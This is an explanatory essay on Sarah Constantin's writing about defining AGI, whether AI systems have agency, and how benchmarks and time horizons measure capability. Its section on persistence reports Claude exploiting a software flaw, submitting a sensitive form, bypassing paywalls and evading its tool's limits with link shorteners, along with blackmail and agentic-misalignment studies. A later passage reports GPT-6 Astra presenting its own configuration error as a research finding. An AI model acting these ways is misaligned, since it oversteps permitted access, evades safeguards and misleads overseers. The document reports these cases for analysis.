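# Sarah Constantin on defining AGI and measuring AI capabilities

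## Constantin's essays and the competing meanings of AGI

Sarah Constantin is a mathematician who has worked in machine learning and writes the Substack newsletter *Rough Diamonds*. In essays going back to the 2010s, she asks what human intelligence has that AI systems lack, and how likely the AI industry is to supply it. AI with abilities as broad as a human's is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers and companies agree on that rough meaning but differ over which abilities count and how to test for them, so two people can disagree about whether the same system is AGI. Constantin has also changed her own mind, withdrawing in May 2024 her argument from the year before that machine learning was not on track to produce anything like a human mind.

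### Career and essays

Constantin earned a mathematics degree at Princeton in 2010 and a doctorate at Yale in 2015, in applied harmonic analysis, which studies how to break signals into simpler components. Her personal site then lists jobs at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software; Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which uses machine learning to look for drugs; and Starsky Robotics, which worked on self-driving trucks. The profile she wrote for *Rough Diamonds* matches this and adds that she analysed video with machine learning at Starsky and later worked on AI-controlled factories at Nanotronics. She also founded a longevity research nonprofit, now defunct, which found that ground-up pineal glands do not make mice live longer. By March 2025, when the magazine Pirate Wires reprinted her *LLM applications I want to see*, she was a program officer at Renaissance Philanthropy, funding AI tools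 for advanced mathematics.

Most of these jobs involved applying machine learning to physical things such as cells, trucks and production lines. That background is less common among people who write about AGI than software or philosophy, and it helps explain why she doubts that a system can master the physical world by reading about it. None of the listed employers built large language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained to predict text that now dominate the field, so these jobs did not give her inside experience of building them.

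The essays that bear on AGI and AI capabilities are few, and most of the newsletter is about biology:

- *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (February 2019) compares the fluent text of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with the reasoning that people do only when they pay attention.
- *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* (April 2023) argues that AGI is far off because AI systems lack agency, the ability to pursue goals in the world persistently by working out what one's actions will cause.
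- *Rethinking AI* (May 2024) takes back much of the 2023 essay, though not the claim that the models of the day lacked agency.
- *The Great Data Integration Schlep* (later in 2024) describes the labour of getting industrial data into a state in which any machine-learning system can use it.
- *I Vibecoded a Dispute Resolution App* (September 2025) reports what she learned from building software with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

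*Rethinking AI* appeared on 24 May, according to the *Rough Diamonds* archive. In the summer of 2025 Constantin wrote mainly about consciousness, in a series that covered attention, sleep, anaesthesia and the sense of self. Her idea of general intelligence has to be pieced together from essays mainly about other subjects, and its distinctive features are easier to see once the standard definitions have been laid out.

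### Three families of definition

OpenAI gives the best-known economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It measures AI against paid tasks, which is appealing because it ties AGI to something people care about and can partly observe, who or what does the work. But "most" could refer to the number of tasks or to the wages paid for them, and whether a system qualifies also depends on whether manual work counts. The target can also move, since the market value of a task tends to fall once a machine does it cheaply.

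Cognitive definitions drop the reference to pay and compare the system with a human mind. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, collects several of them. Google DeepMind has used "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, asks for a system that can exhibit *all* the cognitive capabilities of humans. Getting from "most" to "all" may take years of research. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper with more than thirty authors, uses a well-educated adult as its standard and divides that adult's abilities into domains borrowed from the psychology of intelligence testing.

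A group at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris preferred a scale to a threshold. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the group's 2023 paper grades systems from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", and grades narrow systems separately from general ones. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso the 99th. Morris and her colleagues deliberately scored what a system can do, not how it does it. Such a grade is more informative than a yes or no, although someone still has to decide which tasks to include and how to grade a system that is Expert at one task and barely Emerging at another.

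The remaining family of definitions concerns what Morris's group left aside. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, two of the researchers who brought the term AGI into use in the 2000s, wanted a program that solves varied problems in varied domains and that also "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses". François Chollet, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of judging AI by its skill at familiar tasks, doesn't require worries or feelings, only that a system efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. A large stock of already learned skills satisfies neither definition.

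A system could meet one of these definitions and fail the others. Suppose a company trains a model on the records of every white-collar occupation, and the model then keeps books, drafts contracts, reads scans and writes software better than the people who used to do so. Its developers freeze it after training, so it retains nothing from one job to the next. If office work makes up most of the economy by value, the model meets OpenAI's definition. But if a client installs an undocumented accounting package, a junior clerk can learn it in an afternoon by trying things, while the developers have to collect thousands of examples and train the model again. The model therefore fails Chollet's definition. It also fails Pennachin and Goertzel's, because it never starts anything without an instruction. A bright child has the opposite profile, learning almost anything quickly but outperforming working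 adults at almost no paid job.

*A bad definition of AGI*, a reply to the thirty-author paper, makes the comparison with a child. The critic who wrote it had GPT-5 carry out a change and then asked whether the change was a good idea, and the model answered that it absolutely was not. It would be odd for a hairdresser to give a customer the cut she asked for and then tell her it looked awful. The critic takes such episodes to show that LLMs are still shallow compared with a twelve-year-old, in a way that no list of abilities has yet captured. One anecdote is weak evidence for that, and the fault might only be a lack of tact, which further training could fix. But it does illustrate why some people still don't call systems with high scores AGI.

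### Toner's case for dropping the term

Writing in 2026, Toner argues that cases like the office system have ruined AGI as a shared reference point. If AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, or from preschool to a doctorate, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose among them. But AI turned out to be jagged, meaning that it is expert at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy, so a system may meet one definition years before it meets another. Serious people have already announced that AGI had arrived, in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away.

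Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of neighbouring ideas. She does not object to vagueness itself, and grants that love and justice are vague too. The term was good enough when it was contrasted with narrow programs that read postcodes or filtered spam, because every version of AGI lay in the same direction. Today's systems are inside the cloud, and people can say "AGI" to one another without noticing that they mean different things. In her example, one speaker means OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. She dates the trouble to ChatGPT in November 2022, which was below human level in most respects but plainly general in a way that earlier systems were not.

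Constantin wants speakers to name the event they have in mind instead of saying "AGI". Someone predicting a sharp break with the present could talk about fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, AI that no longer needs humans for energy and chips, or AI with moral status. Someone who only means that AI still has a long way to go can say that, or say "superintelligence", which is just as vague but, for now, refers to something further off. One of her readers doubted that advantage, arguing that people with something to sell were already stretching the meaning of "superintelligence" as they had with "AGI".

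Other writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that AGI is too contested an idea to be the goal of a scientific field, and recommends more specific and more varied goals, with more people involved in setting them. *agi (disambiguation)* traces the whole debate's vocabulary to about fifty people in a small, mostly Californian subculture, and complains that news reports give a quick definition between two dashes and move on.

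Toner's argument succeeds against forecasts that give a year for "AGI" without specifying the abilities involved. It is weaker against writers who specify them, as Constantin mostly does.

### Constantin's standard

The title of the 2019 essay contains a loose definition of general intelligence. When Constantin skimmed OpenAI's published samples of GPT-2's writing, she noticed nothing wrong. When she reread them with concentration, she found contradictions. A unicorn with one horn had four in the next sentence, and in an imitation of Tolkien the morning mist cleared as day turned to dusk. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for a human on autopilot, and that people on autopilot are probably doing something similar to GPT-2. The model lacked effortful attention, which she took to include explicit reasoning. In a reply to a reader, she named arithmetic and the ability to follow a chain of argument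 as central to what sets humans apart from almost all other mammals.

Some of her evidence came from her own experience interviewing job applicants, who all seemed bright in conversation, though most could not solve a simple mathematical problem. Several readers replied that they could tell quite well from conversation who was clever, and Constantin accepted that she had probably overgeneralized from her own experience. Another reader objected that people who are bad at formal reasoning still have a unified picture of the world, and that GPT-2 had none. This seems the better objection, because people keep that picture even when they are not concentrating. The 2019 standard no longer separates people from machines, since current models do arithmetic, follow long arguments and catch contradictions like the one about the horns.

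Another question is whether general intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have more or less of. In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that "superintelligence" was an incoherent idea. Aaronson relays Constantin's reply in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker himself defends the statistical reality of *g*, the general factor that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across nearly all intelligence tests. Constantin asked why *g*, if it measures something real, should stop making sense well above the highest human score.

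Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among humans and does not explain how intelligence works. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating for cars. Models with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but that correlation doesn't explain how an engine works or how to build a supervehicle. He added that if high test scores were the criterion, superintelligence had existed since the 1970s, when short programs could already beat anyone at recalling strings of digits. The jaggedness of later AI supports his point, since a machine can do very well on one task and badly on a similar one, whereas in people a strong result on one test predicts decent results on others. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about computers, and asked what could unite playing music, keeping a calendar and doing hard sums in one device. Constantin's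 analogy with *g* therefore leaves open the possibility of a broadly superhuman system but provides no scale for measuring progress towards it.

By 2024 Constantin had moved on from test scores. *Rethinking AI* comes closest to a definition when it predicts that AI companies will sooner or later build genuine "minds", which she describes as "fully intelligent in every sense that we are". This standard is stricter than OpenAI's definition. The office system could take over most paid work and still not be a mind in this sense, because human intelligence includes having goals of one's own and pursuing them. Constantin writes in the same essay that humans and other mammals clearly have "agency" or "goal-seeking", that it may involve awareness of one's own existence, and that no current model had it. Her standard is close to Hassabis's "all" in breadth, but the kind of intelligence it requires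 is closer to what Pennachin and Goertzel describe, though she does not require worries or feelings.

Together with the 2019 essay, this gives the standard two parts: explicit reasoning, which humans have and other mammals mostly lack, and agency, which humans share with other mammals. A machine could be strong at explicit reasoning and have no agency, which is roughly how Constantin saw the language models of 2024.

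Unlike Constantin's 2023 essay, from which it borrows, the 2025 essay *AI doom* does not count agency as part of intelligence, since a pocket calculator solves problems without wanting anything and an amoeba pursues its goals with hardly any intellect. It treats agency and creativity as separate requirements for AGI. To illustrate creativity, it quotes Constantin's description of someone mending a gadget, who tries all the usual tricks on autopilot and then stops, looks again and sees how the parts fit. The disagreement is largely about labels, since neither writer would call a system AGI if it solved every problem put to it but never set itself one.

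So demanding a standard is hard to apply. "Every sense that we are" is open-ended, and Constantin admits that she does not fully understand what agency is. "Sooner or later" also sets no date by which the prediction could be marked wrong. Her narrower statements are much easier to score. In the same essay, she bets that no drug will enter clinical trials without some test in cells or tissue outside the body before the animal tests, however good AI models of proteins become. Toner asks for this sort of claim, which can be made without using the word AGI.

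## The argument that AI systems lacked agency

*Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, the essay of April 2023, does not depend on an agreed meaning of AGI, because its premises name particular abilities. Constantin was explaining why she did not expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In outline, she argued:

1. An AI that is dangerous in its own right must have agency, so it must pursue goals in the world persistently.
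2. Agency requires a world model, causal reasoning, and goals that survive an ontology change, meaning a change in the basic concepts with which the system describes the world.
3. The machine learning of 2023 was not on course to supply these.
4. Dangerous autonomous AI was therefore not near.

According to *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, a post recommending the essay, Constantin expects AGI with agency to take more than ten years, which means April 2033 at the earliest. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, but her reasons for it can be checked now. In her argument, agency requires all three abilities, so a system that lacks any one of them is not an agent. An opponent has to show either that AI has all three or that agency does not require one of them.

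Some readers thought the essay defended the wrong point. It granted that alignment, giving an AI goals compatible with what people want, is hard, and disputed only how soon the problem would arise. One reader replied that anyone who thought alignment was very hard should be very worried even if AGI was a long way off. Another expected investment to grow enormously over the following decade, and thought that in fifteen years the best researchers would be working on whatever was still missing. Both are right that the argument only gives reason to expect a delay, since it includes no claim that agency is impossible for a machine.

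For the same reason, a popular argument from mathematics does not address Constantin's argument. A theorem shows that, for a very wide class of functions, some neural network approximates the function as closely as one likes. Proponents conclude that if the brain computes a function, a network can do what the brain does. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, which collects replies to the 2025 essay *AI doom*, quotes the podcaster Ben Chugg's answer. The network may have to be exponentially large, and the theorem guarantees only that it exists. It guarantees nothing about the networks that companies actually build and train, which are the subject of Constantin's third step.

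### World models

A system that has learned only which words go together can finish the sentence "he dropped the glass and it" with "broke". A system with a world model can also predict what happens if the glass lands on a mattress. The two give the same answer to most ordinary questions, so the difference shows only on questions unlike what people usually write.

One reader accepted that AGI needs a world model but doubted that anyone could tell when an AI had acquired one, since nobody can point to a particular weight in a network and say that the world model is there. The reader concluded that people should act as though AGI might be close. This is a fair case for caution, but it doesn't show that AGI is close. If outsiders can't detect a world model, they can't rule one out either, which makes Constantin's third step harder to defend or refute.

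Behaviour still gives some evidence, and by 2025 it had persuaded at least one writer who shared Constantin's general conclusion. *AI doom* denies that language models are agents, but argues that they could keep improving at predicting text only by working out rules about causes and the world, including rules that solve problems absent from their training data. On that view, Constantin was right that something was missing but wrong about two of her three requirements, so the argument depends mainly on persistence and on where a system's goals come from.

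### Causal reasoning

Constantin writes, "Agency requires reasoning about the consequences of one's actions." An agent has to work out that a step would bring its goal closer and that it would not reach the goal without that step. This reasoning is causal because it concerns what would happen if the agent acted, and counterfactual because the agent compares actions it cannot all take.

The example of wind and trees, which came up in the discussion of the essay, shows why watching isn't enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is windy half the time and that trees sway with probability 0.9 in wind and 0.1 without it. Somebody who keeps a diary will record wind and swaying on 45% of occasions, calm and stillness on another 45%, and each mismatch on 5%. The trees sway half the time, and when they do, the probability of wind is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

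Now take the absurd theory that swaying trees cause the wind. On this theory the trees sway half the time for reasons of their own, and wind follows with probability 0.9 if they sway and 0.1 if they don't. It predicts exactly the same diary, and another thousand pages of entries would not help. But the two theories disagree as soon as someone shakes the trees:

| | If wind causes swaying | If swaying causes wind |
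|---|---|---|
| Chance of wind when an observer sees the trees sway | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of wind when someone shakes the trees | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the notation of causal inference, the top row is P(wind | sway) and the bottom row is P(wind | do(sway)), where "do" means that someone set the trees moving from outside. An agent deciding whether to shake trees to get wind for a kite needs the bottom row. A model that has only read text depends on what other people have written down. Their writing contains a good deal of causal knowledge, since people write that the wind shook the trees, and report experiments. The model can learn those conclusions without experimenting, but it gets less help with a mechanism nobody has described.

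Another commenter doubted that humans have this ability by nature, because the difference between correlation and causation is so hard to explain to someone new to it. The baseball player Mark Teixeira wore odd socks because he had once played better in them. But people can use an idea that they can't state. A fielder catches a ball without solving the differential equations that describe its path, and a cat learns that batting at a toy makes it move. Teixeira's mistake shows that people draw bad causal conclusions, not that they can't draw any.

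The more damaging objection came from a reader who asked why AI systems could not get their data from video games. The reader agreed with Constantin that there would be little investment in robots that could learn by acting on the physical world, a judgment she later dropped. A player's moves are interventions, AI systems had already learned multiplayer games by playing them, and such data would only get cheaper. This answers the logical point of the wind example, because a system that presses a button and watches the result is doing the equivalent of shaking the tree. But what it learns may hold only inside the game, where the rules are fixed and trying again is easy.

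Programming has since provided a more useful version of the same thing. An AI that changes a line of code, runs the program and sees which test fails has intervened in a system that people use. Readers whom Deep Dish quotes pointed out that AI companies were applying reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers there. They expected the method to spread. Deep Dish expected a set of finely tuned tools instead, arguing that little in life resembles Go, where a program can play itself endlessly and the winner is always clear. Deep Dish doubted that the method would apply broadly, but in doing so conceded that machines can learn from the results of what they do.

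### Goals that survive an ontology change

Constantin's third requirement is that an agent be able to carry its goals over when its understanding of the world changes. A jeweller who wants pure gold, and then learns that gold consists of atoms with 79 protons, has little trouble redefining purity as the share of atoms that have 79 protons. If a system's goal is defined only in its old concepts, the system may end up pursuing something that no longer makes sense, or nothing at all, when its understanding improves.

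Constantin gives the example of a chess engine trained on a single format for representing the game. It may play very well when given a position as a grid of numbers, but it generally cannot transfer its knowledge to another format, such as a photograph of the board. A human player can switch between the two formats with little effort.

One objection is that an engineer can attach a vision network, which reads the photograph and passes the position to the engine. Others replied that this joins two systems with some code but teaches neither of them anything, since the vision network still can't play chess and the engine still can't see. One commenter disagreed because brains have specialised parts too. No single neuron pursues a goal in the world, though the person does, so the commenter argued that the assembled system should count.

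That seems right about what to count, but it leaves out who joined the parts. In the chess case, the engineer noticed that the photograph and the grid described the same position, and wrote the code to translate between them. If the AI had done both itself, the joined system would be decent evidence against Constantin. Current coding models can write such code. Translation between languages was a better counterexample even in 2023, because a single network could translate between two languages without having seen any direct translations between them.

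Even so, changing format is the easy case, because the grid and the photograph describe the same game and somebody already knows the rule that connects them. The jeweller's case is harder because the old concept turns out to be incomplete. One reader took the deeper argument to be that an AI must model itself well enough to notice when its own concepts are mistaken, and that nobody knew how to build such an AI. An optimistic answer is that some concepts are so useful for describing the world that any good modeller will arrive at them, as any good reasoner arrives at arithmetic. If so, improvements in understanding would tend to preserve the concepts that goals depend on. But we can't tell from success at chess or translation whether "human welfare" is as stable a concept as the number two.

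### Whether a prompt can draw agency out

Several critics accepted that language models had no goals but argued that this was not reassuring, because a user can give them one. They argued that an AI will behave like an agent when it follows an instruction that requires agency, and that the results could be disastrous if the goal is badly chosen.

A reader defending Constantin objected that a task may need agency without giving the system any, just as asking a pocket calculator to run a shop doesn't make it able to run one. A system that lacks the capacity will do the task badly. The critic answered that the capacity might already be there and only need the right prompt to bring it out, and mentioned that ChatGPT behaved a little like an agent when users asked it to plan. By then the two sides disagreed less than they had seemed to. Both thought that the models of 2023 were probably not agents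 in Constantin's sense, and the critic was making a prediction about later models.

Evidence on that prediction began to appear in 2025. Deep Dish noted that AI agents could by then match people on hour-long tasks at least half the time, yet still had trouble ordering a burrito. It explained that test tasks differ systematically from real ones, and that agents did worse on tasks that were messier and more like those in ordinary life. Their results on messy tasks were also improving.

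The figure of an hour came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and measures their ability as a time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes the usual version as how long humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon had reached about a working week for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

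The week in that figure is how long the work would take a skilled person. A model may finish much faster, so the figure doesn't show that it pursued a goal for five days. It does show that the model can complete such work half the time. Work of that length generally involves many steps that depend on one another and mistakes that need fixing along the way. Recomputing the figures for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were nearly equally hard for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. If the pattern holds for tasks longer than those he studied, going from an hour to a week was a large gain.

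Constantin wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to build machines that could "pursue goals coherently and persistently". Machines can now do this in software when a user assigns the goal and a computer can check the result.

The evidence that AI systems have judgment is weaker. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026 and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable results. However, METR thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit that summary, but METR approved the final text. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Many people who can plan would also fall short of a professional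 standard, so this result isn't good evidence that the models cannot plan.

### Learning after deployment

An agent that pursues a goal for months has to learn as it goes. *AI doom* calls the language model of 2025 "a brilliant amnesiac" because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during use, as in the imagined office system. Companies were trying to get round this by letting models take in more text at once and by adding reinforcement learning. The essay describes these workarounds as expensive and no real step towards AGI.

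In its reply to critics, Deep Dish turned the complaint that AI systems lack agency into minimum requirements for an agent: a standing reward signal, a persistent state, and some way to act on the world to bring it closer to what the agent wants. Current models have frozen weights instead of a standing reward signal, and short-lived instances instead of a persistent state. Its author calls the underlying theory a strong hunch.

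Of these, current systems most clearly have the means of acting, since they run programs and use websites. Engineering can partly provide a persistent state. A model can write notes to a file and read them the next day, which keeps a project going without changing the model's weights. Notes are a poorer substitute for the kind of learning in which practice makes the next job easier. Time horizons are little use for measuring such learning, because each task is scored separately. A model's horizon could double without the model being any better on its hundredth day in an office than on its first. The arguments sceptics made in 2025 have weakened less on this point than on long tasks.

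### Persistence and goals of one's own

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives examples of persistence going wrong. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year.

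Getting around a limit on a tool takes some causal reasoning. The model meets an obstacle, works out that a different route would reach the same page, and takes it. It is hard to describe this without saying that the model was trying to do something, and the critics who expected prompts to draw out agent-like behaviour can fairly cite it. But the behaviour doesn't require Claude to have a goal of its own, since a model without one could evade a page limit because somebody had asked for what was on the page.

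Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog come closer to the other possibility. They include what the company calls agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues "its own motivation against a user's instructions", for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Earlier work in the series had found models taking harmful actions in scenarios that involved blackmail. Deep Dish dismisses the blackmail on the grounds that researchers had prompted Claude to play a part and it did, and that Claude otherwise "happily dies billions of times a day" as conversations end. The artificial scenario weakens the case that the model has a lasting desire to survive. It does much less to weaken the case that the model is dangerous because, as one of the essay's critics pointed out, an AI that imitates a ruthless agent well enough does what a ruthless agent would do.

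One school of thought rejects the distinction. *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that being good at long tasks is more or less the same as having wants, if wanting means reliably steering towards an outcome. A chess program that wins whatever its opponent does behaves as though it wanted checkmate. By this definition, models that can complete week-long tasks want things to a considerable degree. Opponents answer that a system can be excellent at working out which actions would lead to a result without caring whether it happens. Defenders reply that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to plan a long project fully in advance, so whatever carries it out must keep steering as surprises come up. That is persuasive for a single project, but it doesn't show that the steering continues after the project ends.

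Constantin's own test, in 2024, was stricter. *Rethinking AI* suggests that an AI might need awareness of its own existence before it could robustly pursue things like "self-protection" and "accruing resources". Evidence of this would be a model that worked towards the same end across unrelated jobs when nothing in its instructions suggested that end. Evading a page limit to finish an assignment would not count, though it can still do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes safeguards including a classifier that flags a model for aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, whether or not the model had any goal beyond the task.

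## What benchmark trends show, and what factories and laboratories add

Six years before her essay on AI doom, Constantin (2017) asked in *Performance Trends in AI* how much deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had improved on older methods. She gathered published results on games, perception and language, and checked whether each trend jumped when deep learning arrived.

| Task | Scale | What Constantin saw |
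|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating, based on who beats whom | Roughly linear progress, without deep learning in the best engines |
| Go | Elo rating | AlphaGo well ahead of earlier programs, on far more hardware |
| Atari games | Score relative to a professional human tester | A trend that looked exponential |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Accuracy | A jump in 2012, then levelling off |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Error rate | 0.7–0.8% in 1998, 0.4% within five years, 0.21% within twenty |
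| Speech | Word error rate | A jump in 2011, and 6.3% on phone conversations by 2016 |
| Translation | Overlap with a reference translation | No clear trend |
| Analogies, question answering, paraphrase | Accuracy | Steady gains, with no extra boost from deep learning |

Constantin cited a graph by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in which exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware produced only roughly linear growth in its Elo rating. She concluded that deep learning mattered in games mainly because it turned faster chips into better play.

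Since the clear jumps were in images and speech, she speculated that deep learning suited sensory data and might be unable to do what people do with "concepts and symbols and principles". She illustrated this with a video of an AI playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock down a wall. The AI had found the best strategy, tunneling through the bricks so that the ball bounces behind them. But it moved the bat in jerks and didn't put it where the ball was about to land. Constantin called this creative learning without conceptual learning, because the AI hadn't learned the law of reflection.

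The next leap came in language, where she had seen no benefit at all. The network design behind today's LLMs appeared in June 2017, five months after the survey. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The speculation about symbols was wrong. Her more cautious conclusion, that the data gave no reason to think deep learning was on its way to general AI, was fair in 2017, but the flat trend for one generation of methods predicted the next generation's progress poorly.

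*Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, by Eckersley and Nasser, lists the survey among the sources of inspiration and data for the Electronic Frontier Foundation's project on AI progress.

### Why a score is not an amount of intelligence

Constantin corrected the survey soon after publishing it. She had written that progress in image recognition was slowing, but readers told her it only looked that way because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On a logarithmic scale of errors, progress on ImageNet was roughly linear from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

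An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A system's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%. The last column gives its chance of completing a twenty-step job without a mistake, assuming errors at different steps are independent. The first entry is therefore 0.9²⁰.

| Error rate | Accuracy | −log₁₀(error rate) | Twenty steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1 | 12% |
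| 1% | 99% | 2 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 3 | 98% |

The system's progress can be described correctly in three ways. It seems to be running out of room to improve when measured by accuracy, and to be improving steadily when measured by the logarithm. For someone who needs all twenty steps done correctly, the system went from useless to useful in a single improvement and hardly changed after that.

Chess produced a dispute of this kind. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) responds to objections to an earlier post, which had used the linear rise in Elo ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing does not always bring exponential growth in performance. Some readers had objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. The arithmetic partly supports them. A lead of 400 Elo points means expected scores in the ratio 10 to 1, so a program that gains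 50 points a year will be ahead of its present self by 10 to 1 after eight years and by 100 to 1 after sixteen. Constantin had noted the same equivalence in 2017. But a program that wins a hundred times as often need not understand chess a hundred times as well, because it may only have stopped making mistakes.

Outside games, there is usually no opponent to beat. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tries to put models on one scale by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

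score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped curve that converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch then looks for the values that best fit all the results together. With α set to 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. Those intervals come from the curve, which is a convention. Another curve could fit about as well and would leave the models in much the same order, but with different gaps between them.

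Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The order of the three models is better supported than the equality of the two gaps. The same caution applies to graphs of progress over time. Epoch's index has risen in a roughly straight line, while METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards when plotted in hours. Much of that difference disappears if the hours are plotted on a logarithmic axis. Fithian found that difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, which is some reason to prefer that axis, though only for the software tasks he studied.

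A test can also be a weak proxy for what people care about. Constantin found an example in translation. Google's new neural system of 2016 scored no better on word overlap than some systems had in 2012, but human judges rated its translations 60–87% better than the old ones. The mix of tasks can also change which model ranks first. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics, with 170, but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall, though they call it bad at software engineering. Their 206 tasks cover fields where they expect frontier AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. A benchmark that weighted every industry by its size might well rank a different model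 first.

### Measuring jaggedness

In 2017 Constantin could find no estimates of how well AI was learning to generalise from one domain to another. A single index doesn't fill that gap, because a model that is mediocre at every task can have the same average score as one that does very well on half the tasks and very badly on the rest. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring how uneven a model's performance is.

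For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. They cap the result at a limit such as ±3 so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate the index. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these capped results across tasks. A model that is the same number of standard deviations above or below the human average on every task has a J of 0.

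Their worked example uses two tests. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, people average 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, or 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. The mean of the two results is 0.49 and J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but more on the puzzles, scoring 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 0.47 above it on ARC-AGI-1. Its mean rose to 1.38 and its J fell to 0.91, so by this measure the newer model was more capable and smoother.

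Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The baselines are also inconsistent, since the mathematics score is relative to unusually able students and the puzzle score is relative to people in general. Against ordinary adults, the mathematics score would presumably be higher, and so would J. Because of the cap, J is 0 once a model is more than three standard deviations above people on every task, even if it is vastly better at some of those tasks than at others. That is defensible for an index of how alien AI looks to people, but J would then no longer help anyone compare one AI's strengths with another's.

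### Tests on real work

Epoch's study of its own office avoids some of these problems by using the employer's standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, published in October. The tasks were ones Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Graders used a checklist of what they would expect from a human employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%.

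Hong and her colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier items on the checklist. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, despite being given many examples of Epoch's house style, produced a chart too cluttered to read, while an Epoch designer drew a clean one. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

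In the November study, Hong found that no model met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index. This illustrates the proxy problem. Epoch is a small research organisation that graded the work by its own taste, so the exact figures may not apply to other offices. The standard is also achievable for some work. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step.

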